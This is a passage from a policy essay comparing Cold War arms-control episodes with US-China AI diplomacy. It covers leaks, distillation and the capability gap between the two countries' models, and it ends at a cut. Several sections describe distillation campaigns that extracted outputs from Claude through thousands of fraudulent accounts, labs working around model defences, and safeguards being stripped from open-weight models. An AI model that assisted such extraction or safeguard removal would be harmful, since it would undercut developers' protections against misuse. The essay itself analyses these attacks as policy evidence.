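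Barton Bernstein reconstructed the episode in *Crossing the Rubicon: A Missed Opportunity to Stop the H-Bomb?* (1989). A pause might have slowed Soviet scientists, because the American test showed them that a much more powerful design existed, but there is little reason to think it would have stopped them. They were already at work, and they tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

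The panel's proposal still carried fairly little risk. If Moscow had accepted the pledge and then tested when it actually did, Washington would have known within about nine months and could have tested its own device soon afterwards. Nitze's objection is stronger if the Soviets had kept the pledge until they had secretly caught up, but they could not have been sure that a radically new design worked without testing it.

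### Missiles with several warheads

A *MIRV*, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, lets one missile deliver several nuclear warheads to different targets. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces how the United States developed MIRVs and declined to trade them away. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965, partly as insurance against Soviet missile defences, which several warheads could overwhelm. MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first in a crisis, since a few accurate missiles could destroy many of the other side's missiles in their silos.

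Satellites or radar could probably detect MIRV flight tests. After testing was complete, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile carried one warhead or several, so a ban on deployment would have required inspectors, whom Moscow would not admit. An easily verified ban therefore had to come before either side had tested enough to field the weapon.

The Soviet Union rejected Johnson's 1964 proposal to freeze strategic weapons because it would have preserved American superiority. When Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, for talks in 1967, Kosygin changed the subject. The Soviet Union was building missiles rapidly, and its leaders wanted to reach parity first. Kosygin signalled in June 1968 that he was ready to talk. The United States carried out its first MIRV test on 16 August. Later that month, the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia prevented the talks. Raymond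 Garthoff, an American official who worked on the negotiations, believed that Johnson would otherwise have been prepared to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences.

Richard Nixon had more time than Johnson, since the United States had flown only seven MIRV tests by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the following year. Senator Edward Brooke called for a joint moratorium on testing. Gerard Smith, Nixon's chief arms negotiator, proposed that both countries stop where they were. Smith's agency warned that the Soviets could put eight warheads on each of their largest missiles by 1978, so 400 such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that a moratorium would require trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told him it would limit his options, and Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan.

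In April 1970 the Americans offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, with on-site inspections. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment, but not testing, without inspections. Each offer suited the side that made it, because the Americans had nearly finished testing and the Soviets had not begun. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger wrote their offer to satisfy Congress and to fail in Moscow. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of notes for officials defending the SALT agreement, reproduced on a private website, instead blames the Soviet counterproposal for the failure to agree on a ban. The counterproposal was unhelpful, but Kieninger's documents show that the White House did not want its own offer to succeed.

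The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. The interim agreement on offensive weapons capped the Soviet Union at 1,607 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States at 1,054. According to the Defense Department's official history, it limited neither multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) nor the number of warheads. By one White House count, the Americans could have about 5,900 warheads on their missiles and the Soviets 3,700. Kissinger told senators in June that confining the competition to technology gave the United States a significant advantage.

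Ten months later Kissinger warned Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could put the United States at a disadvantage. In May 1973 Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, not to test MIRVs on land-based missiles, although the United States would keep its own. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger admitted that August that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The Soviets began testing that summer and deployed MIRVs in 1974, then added about 500 warheads a year.

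Kieninger calls the decision a mistake, and the American lead turned out to be worth less than Nixon expected. But Kieninger relies on American documents and acknowledges that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan. The Soviets also never raised MIRVs at the exploratory talks in late 1969.

The Soviets were more willing to limit missile defences than MIRVs. In April 1970 they quickly accepted an American suggestion that each country defend only its capital, and in December, according to *Nixon and Arms Control*, they formally proposed settling defences first and leaving offensive missiles for later. This would have let them go on modernising their missiles, so the proposal also served their own interests. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites. Much the same people had negotiated on defences and MIRVs in the same years, when most of the planned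 systems did not yet exist, but they reached an agreement only on defences.

### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which requires its members to give up biological weapons entirely, is only loosely an example of diplomacy before a weapon was ready. The United States had already developed biological weapons, and Nixon had renounced them in November 1969 without waiting for Moscow. But the treaty came before genetic engineering, which scientists first achieved in 1973.

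An agreement on biological weapons had looked much harder twenty years earlier. At the panel's meeting in May 1952, Oppenheimer called the problem of safeguards against them "baffling" without an international control body like the one proposed for atomic energy. Bush pointed out that the United States could not promise to use such weapons only in retaliation. Nobody had solved the problem of safeguards by 1972, but by then the American government no longer wanted the weapons, and it signed a treaty without inspections.

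The Soviet Union also signed the convention but secretly kept developing biological weapons. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare five security agreements for lessons about AI. They note that the convention left governments to settle suspicions by consulting one another, and that defectors eventually exposed the Soviet programme. They conclude that an agreement on AI will probably need effective verification. The United States rejected one proposed way of verifying the convention because it might expose proprietary information, and AI companies could be expected to object to verification on the same grounds.

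Two of the other cases described by Wasil and colleagues show that inspectors can also fail. Syria used chemical weapons despite belonging to a convention that provides for inspections, and an Iranian opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Still, the biological treaty was not a clear success for early restraint, because the Soviet Union violated it. The United States lost little, since Nixon had decided to give up the weapons anyway.

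### What the cases have in common

Missile defence belongs in the comparison because it shared its negotiators and timing with MIRVs but ended differently.

| Case | Lead | Verification | Military demand | Domestic opposition to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb test, 1952 | American, about three years as it turned out | Possible from a distance | High | Strong inside the government |
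| MIRVs, 1968–72 | American, about five years from first test to first test | Possible until testing ended | High | Strong in the White House and Pentagon; much of Congress favoured restraint |
| Missile defences, 1970–72 | Neither country far ahead | American advisers thought it possible without inspectors | Mixed; the Soviets wanted to avoid a costly race | Divided; the American system survived a Senate vote by one |
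| Biological weapons, 1972 | Little advantage that Washington wanted to keep | Almost none | Low in Washington, evidently higher in Moscow | Little in the United States |

The size of the American lead seems to have made agreement harder. American officials thought they could win the next round of the arms race, so they had less interest in stopping, and Soviet officials read proposals to stop as attempts to keep them behind. This was truer of MIRVs than of missile defences, where the Soviets already had a system around Moscow and the Americans were only starting to build theirs.

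Verification made less difference to whether governments agreed than one might expect. In 1952 Washington rejected a test ban it could have monitored, and it later signed a biological weapons treaty it could not monitor. Easy verification would have been most valuable for the two weapons Washington was least willing to give up.

Military demand fits the outcomes better. When the side that was ahead strongly wanted the weapon, its officials found reasons to refuse talks or wrote terms that the other side would reject. Public support for restraint did not overcome this. Brooke won a Senate vote of 72 to 6 for suspending the deployment of new offensive and defensive weapons, but Nixon went ahead with MIRVs. In 1952 the decision never reached the president. In both cases, opposition within a small group of officials mattered more than opposition among voters.

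### Which cases people remember

These comparisons suffer from selection bias, because people write about a refused proposal as a missed chance when the refusal turns out badly. If Soviet engineers had failed to master MIRVs, historians might now cite Nixon's decision as a successful use of American technology, and Smith's plan would interest only specialists. Critics' lists of failures therefore probably make early restraint look wiser than a full list of refused proposals would.

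The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept weapons off that continent, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred nuclear weapons from orbit. Both came early, but they do not prove that governments should act before a weapon is ready, because their success may have come from low demand rather than timing. A ban is easiest to agree on and to keep when neither side much wants what it forbids. Low demand is not a perfect explanation, since President Johnson had to push the Outer Space Treaty through over military resistance. A better test would compare early and late offers, all on fair terms, for several weapons that both armed forces badly wanted, but the Cold War provides very few such offers.

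### Whether being early helped

The offers that reached Moscow do not support a simple version of Bohr's claim, because equal terms predict Soviet acceptance better than early timing does. The Soviets refused the freeze of 1964 and the one-sided MIRV test ban of 1973, although both offers came before they had the capabilities at stake. They readily accepted equal limits on missile defences in 1970. In November 1974, after deploying MIRVs, they agreed in principle to a ceiling of 1,320 MIRV launchers for each country. The biological treaty also applied equally to both countries, but Moscow violated it, which shows that a government may sign equal terms without meaning to keep them.

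Being early did help in one respect, because a ban could be simple and need no inspectors while a weapon still needed tests that outsiders could detect. That advantage disappeared for MIRVs when the United States completed its tests in the summer of 1970. But a leader's rival may not want to stop until it has caught up, and by then the leader may have finished testing. The timing was unusually good in 1969, when the United States and the Soviet Union were approaching parity in missiles and MIRV tests had barely begun. Nixon could have found out with little risk whether Moscow would agree to a ban, since the United States could have resumed testing if Moscow refused.

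The precedents therefore support approaching Beijing early only if Washington can offer terms that do not simply preserve an American lead, and if the rule covers something outsiders can observe. AI has no obvious equivalent of a missile test. The nearest is perhaps a large training run, which Klyman and Piliero want governments to announce to each other, but seeing that a company is training a model does not reveal what the finished model can do.

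## What leaks of AI algorithms and model weights leave to bargain with

Beijing will accept terms only if they include something it wants, and leaks may have left Washington with little to offer. If Chinese companies can steal, copy or download American AI advances, China will have those advances whether or not it agrees to hold back. On this view, the United States cannot get restraint in exchange for sharing its advances, just as Roosevelt could not have gotten it from Stalin by offering a bomb design that Soviet spies were already sending home.

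The objection succeeds only if the leaks are large and cover everything Beijing might want. An advance can leave an American laboratory in a published paper, with an employee who changes jobs, or in stolen company documents. Thieves can copy a model's weights. A competitor can use *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer can also publish the weights itself, creating an *open-weight model* that anyone can download. Each route carries something different, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

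### Papers, people and open weights

Much AI knowledge was never secret. At NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, 41 per cent of the authors in a 2025 sample worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). One conference does not represent the whole workforce, but if researchers in China write at least as many of these papers as those in the United States, it makes little sense to treat published research as a leak from one country to the other.

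Employees take know-how with them when they change jobs, often legally, and at least one programme backed by the Chinese government offers foreign-based specialists funding and investment to come to China. Know-how spreads slowly this way, but experienced people bring practical knowledge that documents leave out.

Open-weight releases also carry Chinese advances to the United States. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and promised to publish the weights later that month. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* described it as the largest open language model ever. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that no country acting alone is likely to contain open-weight models, because people can easily copy them across borders.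 An agreement to limit such releases might therefore interest both governments, but China might have to give up more than the United States to comply.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI computing systems. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing AI trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The jury found that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

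In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because no rational jury could have been sure that Ding "knew or intended" that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his order. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison for the trade-secret thefts. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October. That month the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the case, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

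The files covered Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They would help a company that already had the chips run a large computing cluster, but they did not contain a trained model. More than three years passed between the thefts and the sentence, so court records are a poor guide to what thieves are taking now. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs worked for the Soviet government, whereas the surviving convictions establish only that Ding stole from his employer, a difference that matters for diplomacy.

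### Stolen weights

A theft of weights would damage the American bargaining position more than any other leak, but there is very little public evidence about how likely it is. In 2024 researchers at RAND listed 38 ways of attacking a laboratory to obtain its weights and graded defences on five levels. They concluded that nobody could yet reach the top level, which was meant to withstand the most capable states. Those findings are now two years old. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, tightened its protection of weights, mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim that the new measures would stop the most capable governments.

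Neither the Ding case nor the distillation campaigns reported in 2026 involved stolen weights. This is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet and the victim may not know.

A thief who stole a model's weights could run and study that model, but would still need the people, data and compute to build its successor. Meanwhile, the laboratory that lost the weights would go on to build a better model. Running a stolen model for many users would also take a great deal of hardware. A few days after launching its own model, Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop registering new users because it was short of computing capacity, according to The Insider.

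A shortage of compute protects the value of any one model only temporarily. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system as capable as OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Most of that saving applies to running finished models. The hardware for the largest training runs remains concentrated in a few places, so the shortage protects the ability to build new models much better than it protects old ones.

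### Distillation through public access

A company that sells access to a model has to show customers its outputs, so a competitor posing as a customer can collect them for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories in this way, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that developers routinely and legitimately distill their own models, but objected to competitors doing it covertly.

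The American government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned of campaigns that let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of conducting such campaigns since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns (MeriTalk, *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*).

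Two days later Anthropic published figures attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, according to EconoTimes. The Alibaba figure alone is more than nine times the total Anthropic gave for three companies in February, although the periods differ. At the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

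The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the charges. The fullest reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce on 9 September, and The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* includes a translation. The ministry called the accusations baseless and distillation a neutral method used by developers everywhere. It said that American companies' own reports showed them distilling Chinese models extensively, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Computer Weekly points out that American developers are also accused of training their models on other people's data without permission, which weakens their moral position but has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

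The evidence that they took place is fairly strong. The American companies can see the accounts and the traffic, and three security agencies made the same charge. But the companies have a commercial interest in blaming competitors, and outsiders cannot easily check how the companies traced accounts to particular Chinese firms.

There is much less evidence about how much distillation helped. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' development strategy, as CyberScoop quotes them. The Brookings Institution, cited by Just Security, was more cautious, saying that it may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get close to American performance with far less compute. The number of exchanges can't settle the question, because some may have served customers as well as, or instead of, training a model. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar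 Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research model design, which would benefit a competitor even if it never trained a model on Claude's answers.

Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove that a particular model came from copying. In July Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, while developing K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence for this. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests distillation, but a model might also pick up the habit from Claude's answers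 on the web.

Anthropic's later evidence fits the White House claim only loosely. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that just one of the company's distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Infobae describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, and reports that most of the requests Moonshot redirected went to the less advanced Opus models. This does not refute Kratsios, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish.

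Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to an older model because Fable's defences were harder to break. In October Anthropic said that early results from new safeguards showed distillers getting 90 to 99 per cent less data, according to EconoTimes. If that holds up, the amount that leaks depends partly on how much a company spends on stopping it. But Anthropic was measuring its own product soon after the change, and distillers can move to a less protected developer. According to Lawfare, the grey market in access is unlikely to disappear while it is so profitable.

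### What a leader can still trade

Copying affects the possible parts of an American offer very differently:

| Item | Effect of a leak | What is left to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | A copy is as useful as the original | Only the time before the rival obtains or rediscovers them |
| Weights | Theft delivers a finished model; distillation delivers an imitation | Lawful access, and models that have not leaked |
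| Chips | Smugglers can move them but nobody can copy them from a file | Nearly everything |
| Operating know-how | Stolen documents convey part of it | Training, advice and practical experience |
| Safety methods | Copying a model's abilities need not bring its safeguards | Unpublished methods, and help in using published ones |
| Warnings of incidents | A spy cannot steal a warning before there is anything to report | Prompt and reliable notice |
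| The leader's own restraint | None | All of it, if the rival can check |

The objection is therefore strongest for algorithms and weights. But they were never very promising things to offer, because the companies that own them would have to agree and because handing them over would strengthen the rival whose restraint Washington wanted.

Lawful access to models is a more realistic offer. The Commerce Ministry complained that some American companies' user agreements contained "broad geographical restrictions", and Chinese laboratories have used thousands of accounts to get round such restrictions, which suggests that they value access. Illicit access can also stop whenever the developer improves its defences. Washington could encourage companies to sell supervised access to Chinese customers in return for some commitment from Beijing, but lawful customers could distil the models too.

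Chips are the best example of something that leaks have not devalued. The United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14 per cent, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. Smuggling reduces this advantage. American authorities broke up one network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted chips in about seven months, according to Gomes. But smugglers have to obtain and ship every chip, whereas a stolen file can be copied any number of times.

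Leaks could make safety methods more valuable to Beijing. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original models to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. The company has an interest in making distillation sound dangerous, but independent evidence also suggests that safeguards are fragile. Gomes reports that the UK AI Security Institute found people could remove them from open-weight models in minutes. If Chinese companies acquired powerful models faster than they learned to control them, Beijing would have good reason to want help. It would first have to admit the problem, which the ministry's statement on distillation does not do.

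Warnings also keep their value. If an American laboratory discovers that its model behaves dangerously in some situations, a Chinese model trained on its outputs may have inherited the fault, and the Chinese developer would want to know quickly. Chinese intelligence might find out anyway, but officials could not easily ask the Americans about something they had learned from a spy.

The strongest reply to the objection is that most Cold War agreements did not trade secrets for restraint. By 1972 both superpowers had nuclear missiles, and they still agreed to limit missile defences because each wanted the other to hold back. Washington could similarly offer to delay a dangerous kind of training run, or promise not to use AI against Chinese nuclear command systems. Beijing could not get either assurance by stealing an American model. Such promises are harder to check than a limit on missile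 defences, but that would be true even if nothing had leaked.

Washington can now also trade leniency towards the companies it accuses of distillation. In mid-June Reuters reported that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were about to go on an American trade blacklist, but according to Lawfare the administration did not follow through. Washington can offer not to carry out such a threat, but that offer would be a poor long-term basis for cooperation on safety. It would reward companies for stopping something that Washington says they should never have begun, and Beijing already regards the threats as suppression.

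### Whether leaks are a reason to talk sooner

The same facts can also support the opposite conclusion. If American companies cannot keep their secrets, waiting will add little to the American lead, and Washington should bargain with that lead while it still has value.

In 1944, Bush and Conant expected a short lead, so they proposed exchanging information and allowing inspections. The Franck Report allowed for keeping the bomb secret longer if an agreement looked unlikely. The choice between these approaches depends partly on how well secrecy works.

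A likely leak reduces both what China should concede for a secret and what the United States would lose by sharing it. Suppose that, if China had no other way to get the secret, it would be worth *V* to China and the United States would lose *L* by sharing it. If there is a chance *q* that China will soon get it anyway, China should concede no more than about (1 − *q*) × *V* for it, and the United States loses only about (1 − *q*) × *L* by sharing it. If *q* is 80 per cent, both amounts fall to a fifth. Washington could then no longer get a large concession for the secret, but it would also risk little by mentioning it in talks. Ord's judgement that Bohr's plan had little downside rests on the same reasoning.

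This argument supports an early exploratory conversation better than an early trade, and it applies only to things that leak. American chips and restraint keep their value when a model is copied, so leaks give Washington no reason to hurry to trade them. Either could lose value for other reasons, such as Chinese progress in making chips.

The rate of leakage can change, too. If Anthropic sustains its October figures and other developers achieve something similar, keeping a secret through 2027 may be worth more than keeping one through 2026 was. A government that believed this would have some reason to improve security before negotiating. But security against distillation would not protect weights from a capable state, nor would it stop rivals from using published research or making the same discoveries themselves.

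How much Washington gains by waiting also depends on who is right about distillation. If it is the core of these companies' strategy, as the American agencies say, Chinese progress depends on a continuing supply of new American models to copy. A slowdown by American developers would then slow their Chinese competitors too, making restraint less risky to offer. But Washington could also widen the gap without any agreement, by cutting off access. If distillation is only an ordinary aid to laboratories that could manage without it, as the Commerce Ministry implies, cutting off access would not widen the gap by much. This second possibility better supports the case for early engagement, because Washington would have less to gain from waiting.

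Leaks can also weaken political support for an agreement. The Gouzenko spy scandal of early 1946 made sharing atomic knowledge with Moscow harder for Truman to defend, although his government still presented the Baruch Plan that June. The accusations of 2026 have not ended plans for talks so far. In its reply to the American agencies, China's Commerce Ministry said the country was still willing to hold the dialogue on AI that the two leaders had agreed to. Washington has mostly accused companies, and Beijing openly defends the practice they are accused of as normal. Proof that the Chinese state had stolen an American laboratory's weights would be much harder for an American president to overlook.

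## How far ahead the United States was in 1945 and is now

The length of a country's lead affects what it can bargain with. The United States was the only country to have exploded an atomic bomb from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The best American AI models are between a few months and a year ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on who measures and how. This shorter lead weakens the case for early talks on AI in some ways and strengthens it in others.

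### Forecasts of the atomic monopoly

Most American officials and scientists expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin found estimates ranging from two years to never.

Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three estimates in three months of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told a House committee that another great power would take 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how far it neglected security. In November he told senators that the Soviets, working in complete secrecy, would need 15 to 20 years, and probably nearer 20. He justified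 these figures by citing the ruined Soviet economy and his low opinion of Soviet engineers. He was also relying on his Combined Development Trust's control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, a reason he could not give in public.

Many of the physicists who had worked under Groves had met their Soviet counterparts between the wars and thought them just as capable. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that a Soviet bomb might take six years. In a 1946 article, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz compared several countries' motives, scientific talent, industry, starting point and access to uranium, and concluded that the Soviets would need five years, until about 1951. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. Some well-informed people made much larger errors. In 1948 Oppenheimer thought the Soviets would have no bomb "for a long time to come". That September, 11 months before the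 test, the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for one and mid-1953 as the probable date.

Bush and Conant had been more accurate than any of them in September 1944, when they estimated that the American lead would last three or four years at most. Their four-year figure was off by less than a year, whether counted from their letter or from the first American test.

Groves was right that ore and industry would hold the Soviets back more than physics. But he assumed roughly normal circumstances, and Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first and strip Eastern Europe of its factories. Gordin concludes that the physicists' forecasts were closer because the science was the one part of the work that state terror could not speed up. The physicists were nearly right partly by luck, since they had underrated the industrial task. Groves also knew more about Soviet spying than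 the other forecasters did, but he seems to have left it out of his calculations.

Forecasters often did not say which Soviet milestone they were predicting. "Five years" could mean five years until the Soviets understood how to make a bomb, had a working reactor, tested a weapon or held a stockpile. Because so many people repeated the figure, it looked like a consensus, and some who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. Gordin points out that the problem was easy by present standards, since it concerned one adversary and one technology that the Americans already knew how to build. Predictions that China will "catch up" in AI have the same fault when forecasters do not say whether they mean matching a test score, training a comparable model or running it for as many users.

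### Measuring the gap in AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many standard tests, or *benchmarks*, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 has been American. Over that period Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The lag is the time since American models first reached a given score, so it changes even when Chinese scores stay the same. An Alibaba model released in July 2025 scored about 145, close to what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in March. Models that Moonshot and DeepSeek released that November and December also scored about 145, while the best American scores rose from about 147 to 154. On those figures, the lag roughly doubled from four months by the end of the year. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's December model ranges from 141 to 147, and it finds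 that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the six-point uncertainty equals about five months of progress, not much less than the average gap.

Another Epoch AI estimate is easy to confuse with that one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison leaves out Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private, and it would count an American open-weight model as a follower. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. The four-month and eight-point figures can both be correct if the frontier moved faster than that in 2026, so assuming a steady pace is not a reliable way to convert points into months.

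The UK AI Security Institute measures the gap in one ability, breaking into computer systems. In July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

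The institute used two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best American models of February. The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the institute thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. On a cyber version of Epoch's index, the newer GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

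The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, covers more ground. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind. CAISI's method comes from educational testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

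p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, which sounds like a much larger lead than eight months.

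The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent on a well-known set of science questions, against 96 per cent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, it scored 44 per cent against 78. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, and good models get similar scores on the easier ones. This is a reason for caution about the finding in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reported by Caixin Global (2026), that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7 per cent apart. A small difference in scores is also a poor guide to how long it would take to close.

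Three evaluators have looked at DeepSeek V4 Pro, and their results show how far a single model's lag can vary:

| Evaluator | Tests | American models it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as summarised by CAISI | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
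| AISI | Simulated attack on a company network | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

DeepSeek had a commercial reason to choose tests that favored its model. CAISI belongs to a government that wants its own companies to lead, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions. CAISI's figure is the better guide to general ability, while AISI's results are more useful to someone worried specifically about cyberattacks, so an average of them would not be meaningful.

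Measurements also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). When the British and American institutes tested K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, but this is a guess about the effects of tighter chip controls and defences against distillation. It also treats Epoch's six-to-seven-month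 gap on cyber tasks as a measure of general intelligence.

### What the measurements leave out

All these evaluations compare released models. American developers often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though this is its author's personal estimate. If the estimate is about right, Beijing cannot observe part of the lead it would be negotiating over.

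A lag measured in months can also understate the American lead when ability jumps suddenly. When GLM-5.2 matched the American models of February, two newer American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already shown some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances. However, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models a little, because it did not tune its setup to get the best out of them.

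The largest omission from benchmarks is scale, because they measure what one copy of a model can do, while a country's power also depends on how many copies it can run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox and campaigns for open models, lists 64 or more AI chips for running it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That estimate applies to open models running on large hosted systems. The best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top one on the index Mozilla used, so an ordinary user with one server is further behind than the headline figure.

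Low prices partly make up for a shortage of chips. At list prices, a full run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but a user with a fixed budget could run it about 70 times as often. How much that helps depends on whether the task works better with many cheap attempts or one very good one.

### Compute and fissile material

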